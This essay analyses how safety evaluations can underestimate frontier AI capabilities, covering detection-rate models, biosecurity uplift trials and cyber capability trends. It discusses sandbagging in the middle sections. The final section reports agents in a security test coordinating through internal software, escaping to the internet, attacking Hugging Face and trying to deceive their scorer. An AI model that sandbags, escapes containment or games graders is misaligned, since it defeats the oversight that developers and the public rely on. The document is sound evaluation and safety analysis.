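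A model can also become more capable after the test, even if its developer never changes it. Users can connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer, which Bengio and colleagues say has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the kind of tools and computing power it expects people to add. This is sensible, but the test then depends partly on a forecast, and if Google underestimates future tools, it will also underestimate what the model can do with them.

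When a developer changes a model, it must decide whether to repeat the full tests. Under Google's policy, this depends on whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities, judged by factors such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. Those scores can miss a large change. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The study was about reliability, not dangerous skills, but general benchmarks could miss a gain in one narrow skill in the same way. Short tests for specific dangers would help, but Google's policy makes them optional.

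Models now recognise tests more often, and the most troubling possibility is that a model performs worse on a test than it could, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, but those experiments do not show how often it has undermined developers' safety tests. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee meeting its own recommended standard for preventing sabotage by AI systems, because these systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

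Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by training it on examples of the dangerous task, so that it learns to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to work for known software flaws but not for skills beyond any human's, since nobody could supply the examples. Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat.

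If one team underestimates a model because its elicitation tools are poor, another team with better tools can correct the result. But a model that sandbags when it recognises a test may underperform for both teams, and their agreement would then make the low estimate look more reliable than it is.

### How gaps in testing delay a warning

Paolo Bova and two co-authors work out the effect of missing or weak tests in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. Each test looks for a certain level of danger. A test for a level above the model's true level always comes back negative, and a test for a lower level may miss the danger. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

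Let $y$ be the model's true level and $\hat{y}$ the estimate. The function $r(u)$ describes how sensitive the testing is around level $u$. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level $x$ is then

$$P(\hat{y} \le x) = \exp\left(-\int_x^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up all the testing between $x$ and the true level. The more testing there is in that range, the less likely every test is to miss. If the sensitivity is constant at a rate $k$, the estimate falls short of the truth by about $1/k$ on average. The average error is half a point at a rate of 2 and two points at a rate of 0.5.

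Suppose models become unacceptably dangerous at level 5 and the testing has a rate of 0.5, which matches the weaker of the paper's two main scenarios. A model at level 6 gets through if no test between levels 5 and 6 detects anything. The probability of this is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. For a model at level 10, the probability falls to $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, because many more tests could detect it.

The paper then supposes that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the testers could not afford to develop harder tests. For a model at level 10, testing between levels 5 and 6 contributes 0.5 to the integral and testing between 6 and 10 only 0.4, so the probability of missing the danger becomes $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%. The formula gives the rest of this table.

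| True level | Average estimate, steady testing | Danger missed, steady testing | Average estimate, thin testing above 6 | Danger missed, thin testing above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 61% | 4.1 | 61% |
| 8 | 6.0 | 22% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8% | 5.4 | 41% |

With steady testing, the dangerous models most likely to get through are the least dangerous ones, those just over the threshold. This is much less true when testing is thin, because the average estimate then rises by only 1.3 points as the true level rises from 6 to 10. A developer could easily mistake a large increase in danger for a small one.

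A developer that tested only for the highest levels would have little idea that its models were approaching the threshold, and might be unprepared when they crossed it. Bova and his co-authors recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

Even when the tests detect a crossing, they may detect it late. If the danger rises by one point each period, the average delay is half a period with a rate of 2 and one and a half periods with a rate of 0.5. The delay also depends on how often anyone runs the tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 developers' policies, found that nine of them address testing frequency.

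In another of the paper's simulations, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back because of commercial competition. Their estimates become more accurate for a while, until the models become too capable for the early tests and the error suddenly increases. Accurate past estimates are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be accurate. The paper also warns of motivated reasoning, in which a developer facing a deadline dismisses the first sign of danger as a false positive and spends its remaining time justifying the dismissal. The developer then keeps its low estimate even though the test detected the danger.

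These percentages don't describe a real laboratory. Bova and his co-authors have not fitted their mathematical model to actual tests, and they doubt that real results would satisfy its assumptions. The model treats danger as a single quantity, although an AI may be good at biology and poor at hacking. It also assumes that each additional test reduces the chance of a miss, which would not hold for an AI that recognised every test and underperformed in all of them.

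### When tests read high

The model also assumes that tests never detect a danger that is not there, which favours the case for worry. The paper makes this assumption for convenience and suggests relaxing it. Real tests can overstate what an AI system can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a system can sometimes answer by shortcuts, without having the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.

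Even a genuine skill may not carry over to real harm. Making a weapon takes materials and practical competence as well as answers, and breaking into a company requires getting past the people defending it. According to Help Net Security, the security laboratory Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software but struggled with well-defended targets and complete attacks. A test that covered only the discovery of flaws would have exaggerated what the model could do alone. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a successful test establishes a lower bound is therefore true of the tested task, but not of the damage a user could do.

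Overestimates can offset underestimates, but only when both errors affect the same judgement about the same model. For example, if a test leaves out the practical difficulties of an attack, the developer may be guarding against more danger than exists, which can make up for some weakness in elicitation. But an inflated score on a virology quiz does not correct a low score in computer intrusion. A developer also cannot count on the offset to last, because the exaggeration shrinks as models become able to deal with the practical difficulties themselves.

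### Margins, early warnings and precautionary classification

The simplest remedy for tests that underestimate capability is a safety margin, which means acting when a model tests below the level thought to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

Under Bova's formula, a safety margin lowers the chance of missing a dangerous model. Suppose the developer acts whenever the estimate reaches 3, although the danger begins at 5. With steady testing at a rate of 0.5, the chance of missing a model at level 6 falls from 61% to 22%. With thin testing above 6, the chance of missing a model at level 10 falls from 41% to 15%. The two-point margin is as large as the average error, so larger errors can still hide a dangerous model. The margin also causes false alarms,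 and the developer would now act on a harmless model at level 4.5 about half the time.

Google creates a margin with "early warning evaluations" and "alert thresholds". The evaluations estimate how close a model is to a critical level, and Google sets the alert threshold low enough that a model will reach it if its successors might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines it more closely and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If the closer examination suggests that the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold instead. Moving it avoids needless alarms, but can also remove a correct warning if the closer examination shares the weaknesses of the original evaluations.

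Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a warning sign could fail to appear early enough to be useful. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous skill may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing, or the sign and the skill may appear together. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin between the two large enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of its models. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a margin, and that the available techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, though it thought the risk was minimal at the time.

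A developer can go further with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule the danger out. It can tighten security first and continue testing afterwards, as OpenAI did with its unreleased Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The safeguards then match the highest capability level that the evidence has not ruled out, rather than an estimate that may be too low. The same approach follows from the $C/L$ rule when the loss ratio is high.

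The method works only if someone notices the uncertainty. A narrowly inconclusive test will lead to precautions, but a clearly negative result will not, even if it is wrong. A model that sandbags well would produce that kind of false negative.

Doubtful cases are also becoming more common. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for all models clearly stronger than the previous one. The precaution therefore did not depend on the classification, which seems sensible when nobody can measure the threshold well.

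Anthropic's current policy no longer relies on detailed tests fixed in advance. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would leave out. But Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it does not commit to following all its recommendations for the industry if its competitors do not.

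The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company is revising its 2023 Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. OpenAI has also begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it moves to outside users. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. These reviews address part of the problem of harm before release, but research on a model still has to begin before anyone knows what it can do.

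Developers' written commitments to all these remedies are still rather loose. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and without such a statement it is hard to judge whether a safety margin is wide enough. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Google and Anthropic have since revised their policies.

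### Releases that a developer cannot undo

What the developer can do after finding its mistake depends on how it released the model. With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can add filters, close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can copy and run them. The developer can't delete those copies.

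At the last step of the chain, open release makes somebody more likely to find the capability, because attackers can retrain the model and are, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators". It also gives attackers more time to use the capability. Suppose a hidden capability leads to the same expected loss every month, and the developer discovers it after six months. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the problem at once, the exposure ends there. If the model was released openly and copies remain useful to attackers for five years, people are exposed for 60 months, and the expected loss is ten times as large. By the $C/L$ rule, a precaution that was worth taking at a 1% chance of danger is then worth taking at 0.1%.

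The tenfold difference would be smaller if defenders adapted to the threat, or if the worst harm came early. Withdrawing a hosted model does not erase instructions a user has already saved or stop a virus that is already spreading. A hosted model can also become an open one if somebody steals its weights, which is why Anthropic recommends protecting against theft as well as limiting what users can do.

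Bengio and colleagues observe that open release may help more researchers study highly capable models. These researchers might find a dangerous capability sooner than the developer would have, and warn the people who need to defend against it. Google's policy allows less protection for a model's weights if the company judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, but that judgement is only as reliable as the company's estimate of what the model can do.

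Some precautions still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models did not acquire dangerous knowledge about biology when developers removed certain material from the training data. That protection does not depend on controlling who runs the model, though an attacker might be able to train the missing knowledge back in. A developer could also offer hosted access to a model for some months before publishing its weights, so that outsiders have a chance to find what the developer's own tests missed while the developer can still withdraw the model.

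## Biology, where experts erred in both directions

Biology is a first test of whether AI exceeds forecasts in dangerous domains often enough to matter. Two studies compared specialists' forecasts of AI performance with the results. The specialists underestimated the models on a written test and overestimated them in the laboratory.

### A threshold that models had already crossed

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that rise would add 1,200 expected deaths a year.

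The test, which its developers describe in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), has 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. They developed it with 57 virologists, who based many of the questions on problems from their own experiments and tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Experts who took the test with internet access scored 22.1% on average, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

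The median respondent in the survey expected no model to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped develop the test, to compare o3 with teams of virologists. They found that o3 could match the best team as of April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

Testing exposed this forecast miss, but it is less clear whether there was also an evaluation miss. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, GPT-4o had outperformed 53% of the experts and o1 89%. GPT-4o had been public for almost a year by then, so people had been using models with considerable skill at virology questions before this test measured it. To call that an evaluation miss, we would need to know what the developers believed about the skill when they released the models.

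The experts thought precautions would work well. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from tricking models into ignoring their restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, those measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. In the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the survey, the 0.4% appears soon after the 1.5%, which can make the reduction look larger than it was. The scenario also required developers to keep the weights of their most capable models private, so the 0.4% does not apply if such models are released openly.

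### A trial in which models helped less than expected

The written test measures what a model knows. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, so measuring it requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025.

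The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes. These core tasks are steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got no technical instruction and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

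Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

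The researchers pooled the results from these tasks and two others. They estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the rate of completing the whole core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But other measures also suggest a modest benefit. People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

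Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| Forecasters | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
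| *Result of the trial* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *0.79* |

Four of the people with models succeeded, whereas the forecast rate of 27% would have meant 21. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The forecasters also expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial's counts suggest an effect between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. However, the forecasters' medians implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial therefore shows that they overestimated how many beginners would finish, but it is much weaker evidence that they overestimated the ratio.

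The forecasters also expected too much of the people without models, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. Virologists overestimated this group the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Even so, their ratio of 1.3 was the closest to the pooled estimates. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

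### How the forecasters changed their minds

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer before the results was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so two fairly typical forecasters could differ by a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a drop of only a third, although the median forecast for people with models had been five times too high. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but 26 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The small drop in the median may be reasonable. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and trained scientists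 could cause either, so the success rate of beginners bears on only part of the risk.

The low starting estimate of 0.3% is stranger. By the time of this survey, o3 had already matched the top virologists, and the median expert in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if that happened. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, so the estimates are not necessarily inconsistent. The experts in the earlier study may have given a higher estimate partly because they took an early match as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. In any case, 1.5% is a poor guide to what forecasters believed once AI had matched the virologists.

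### Why both results can be true

Worse models are unlikely to explain the trial's result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written biology problems and models of the same generation as those in the trial, including o3. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Similar models therefore helped novices much more with written problems than with lab work, where they may not have helped at all.

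Even on written tests, beginners also fail to get some of what a model knows out of it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is better than the average expert, but well below the 43.8% that o3 scored on its own.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this happens because experts write the questions in such tests. An expert who asks a model for help knows the technical terms, can tell when an answer is wrong and knows what to ask next, whereas a beginner may lack all of these skills. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

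Some of the knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models can comment on photographs, but 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded one. The participants may have been bad at using the models, though those who used them more did no better at growing cells.

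Here the two errors could offset each other. Someone who expected models to master virology questions only after 2030, but also expected such a model to make a beginner competent in the laboratory, could have reached a reasonable estimate of the risk in 2026.

### Which result is nearer to harm

The AI Frontiers commentary calls the test a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. It argues that if models gave hundreds of millions of people the skills of a few hundred top virologists, the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. The trial undermines the premise that models can give people those skills, at least for mid-2025 models, since eight weeks with such a model did not give most participants the skills of a virologist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the test more cautiously, as a measure of relevant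 knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. The developer used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in its version, so its score reflects only part of the knowledge the test covers.

The trial is closer to a real attack because its participants had to produce a virus, but their work was easier than an attacker's. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps and avoid the police.

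In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack would be. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, post questions online or ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker could take a year and do all three. A co-author of the trial adds, in a post for METR (2026), that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

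A disappointing trial is therefore better evidence than a high test score about what an unaided beginner could do with mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about what a patient attacker with better tools could do.

### From uplift to expected deaths

Comparing these results with the cost of a precaution requires converting uplift into losses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts this for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti estimates how many people have each level of training, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He multiplies these to get the expected deaths per year.

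He then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. In a randomised trial, models enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make influenza, and a panel of experts judges that models can help produce a satisfactory plan of attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
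|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, both thresholds crossed | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, both thresholds crossed | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

If AI also helped people discover new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

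The ranges are so wide because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. If a third as many people would attempt an attack as Righetti thinks, a third as many would die. The number of people who would try is hard to estimate from history because such attacks have been very rare.

His central figures are medians, and the average is much higher, as with fat-tailed losses. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year once both thresholds are crossed.

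Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. If the thresholds had been crossed, a precaution that prevented half of those deaths would be worth up to $50 billion a year by his figures. The Active Site trial found no sign that models had crossed the first threshold by mid-2025. A gain of 10 percentage points is above the range consistent with its results, and its tasks were easier than making influenza from start to finish.

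Smaller gains could still matter. If the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks applied to everyone in Righetti's model and nothing else changed, expected deaths would rise by a factor of 1.32, from 2,000 a year to 2,640. The ends of the trial's interval give a range from about 600 fewer deaths a year to 2,700 more. This calculation is crude, but it shows that when the possible loss is an epidemic, a statistically insignificant result can fail to rule out a large increase in expected deaths. The result is also consistent with models having added nothing to the risk.

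The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is also less reassuring than it looks, because they started from his report and model and so did not reach their figures independently. Righetti also co-authored the Active Site trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his survey. Much of the quantitative evidence on this question therefore comes from a small group of people, who may share assumptions about the risk.

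### Whether novices are the right people to study

Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. If AI crossed his thresholds, the share able to make a virus would rise from 20% to 40% among those with doctorates and from 1% to 11% among those with bachelor's degrees. That would add 30,000 people able to make a virus in the first group and two million in the second.

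He assumes, however, that a capable biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try as a capable graduate with a bachelor's degree. His rounded figures imply that people with doctorates make up about half of the capable people who try in a given year before the thresholds are crossed, and about a tenth afterward. Which group matters more therefore depends on how much models can already help beginners.

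Experts may also benefit sooner, because they can recognise a wrong answer and need help with only a few steps. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government scientist. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents could let experts test and refine far more designs than before. If developers wait for a trial in which novices succeed, they may learn of the danger only after models have been helping trained people for some time. As the METR post acknowledges, the Active Site trial does not directly address the threat from experts using AI, and a trial with experts would be harder to run because they are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

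The models in the trial are also out of date, since four new frontier models came out while it was running. Randomised trials are especially prone to this lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the median trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026, and the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test, well above o3, according to the newspaper's figures.

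After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with access to AI models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, but this close agreement may only mean that they all adjusted to the same small trial. After overestimating the 2025 models, they may now be underestimating later ones.

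## Computer security, where models outran the trend

In computer security, a tester can have a model attack a whole simulated network as often as the budget allows, without recruiting novices or waiting weeks for cells to grow. Evidence about whether models exceed expectations therefore arrives faster than in biology, and in 2026 most of it suggested that they did.

### How quickly the tasks grew longer

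The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded" both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

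The February revision alone greatly changes a two-year forecast. If the length doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold.

To measure the length, AISI gives models self-contained problems, such as working out how a program functions or exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the problems and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

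AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, but without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI can therefore tell that both models are above the trend, but not how far above.

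The trend before these two models looks fairly solid, since the estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI does not know whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump.

AISI fits its curve to past results and warns that the curve is not a prediction. A model that exceeds the curve is therefore evidence of a forecasting error only if someone used the curve as a forecast.

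### What a simulated attack can show

Short problems test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

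A later version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. But the later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Anyone who took the earlier failure as Mythos Preview's limit would soon have been wrong, even though the model's name had not changed.

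A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, three of them would give about a two-thirds chance of at least one success. In a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert the network's defenders. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

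### A surprise that testing caught

Early signs in training suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, so the company reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model then showed what the company's *System Card* (2026) calls a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

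On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. (By October it was offering newer models, including Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals.)

Mythos Preview was more capable in computer security, a dangerous domain, than AISI's February trend implied. Anthropic discovered the extra capability before deciding whether to release the model, so evaluation did not miss it.

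The company relied heavily on judgement, though. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Some of its usual tests were also too easy to be informative. On 35 challenges from the Cybench competition set, the model succeeded in all ten attempts at each, so a better model could not have scored higher. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark for writing attacks was hard enough when Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview. The testers had it look for unknown flaws in real software instead.

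Anthropic also admits that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that had put it "at risk of underestimating model capabilities". By the time Anthropic announced the model, staff had been using versions of it for six weeks, so any harm from internal use could have happened before then.

Harder benchmarks soon showed how large the jump was. In ExploitGym, a model must write a working attack for each of 898 known flaws that have since been repaired. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded by the intended route on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. Cheng and his co-authors work at Anthropic, but outside researchers led work on ExploitGym.

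Anthropic does not seem to have aimed for these skills. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes them to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that the company did not train the model on security tasks. If so, this is a case of the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, though the skills may have been partly foreseeable. A developer who sees that a model writes much better code has good reason to check how well it can exploit flaws in code. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.2 months, and before Mythos Preview the length of security tasks was doubling about as fast.

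Some sceptics think admirers of Mythos Preview have exaggerated its danger. *Against credulous AI hype* objects to a write-up of Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, in which Opus 4.6 turned a flaw into a successful attack 1% of the time and Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. The essay points out that Anthropic had removed critical defences from the browser, and the system card confirms that the test left out the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

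The objection is fair, and 72% is a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary Firefox user. But it explains less of the gap between the two models, since both faced the same weakened browser. A later benchmark, ExploitBench, tested the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome and left one of its important barriers in place. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got past that barrier for more than half of the flaws tested. Even complete success on ExploitBench was like taking over one browser tab, which still falls short of controlling the machine.

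Cybercrime is so costly that even a modest increase could mean large losses. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that it costs the world $500 billion a year. If the general release of a model raised that by 1%, the extra loss would be $5 billion a year. Losses could also fall overall, because defenders would have the same model.

### Whether the model broke the general trend

In May, METR published its own measurement of Mythos Preview, and many people on social media took it as a sign that AI progress had suddenly accelerated. Marcus disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), arguing that the model was close to the general capability trend.

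Decent evidence supports this. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. When AISI adds Mythos Preview to METR's results for software tasks, the doubling time falls only from 4.2 months to 4. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one new model rarely moves a fitted line much.

Anthropic's own figures, by contrast, show faster improvement. The company keeps a version of Epoch's index that includes its private benchmarks, and compares the recent rate of improvement in its models with the earlier rate. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate is 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the recent period begins. Anthropic says the model appears to be above the previous trend but that the error bars are large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure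 its capability precisely.

Marcus could be right about general capability, and that would not weaken AISI's finding about security, because an index that averages many skills can rise steadily while one of them jumps.

A model that is on the trend can still be dangerous. If security skills double every 4.7 months, models will eventually pass any fixed level of danger without surprising anyone who followed the trend. Marcus's point therefore bears on whether Mythos Preview was more capable than forecast, and much less on how dangerous it was.

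### When models under test reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, models caused real damage during security tests. The largest incident was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running many copies of its models as agents, programs that can take actions on a computer, and had given them tasks from ExploitGym. The company assumed that the agents could not reach the internet and that most of them could not communicate with one another.

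Both assumptions were wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents shared messages through a piece of internal software, used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated the incident together, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

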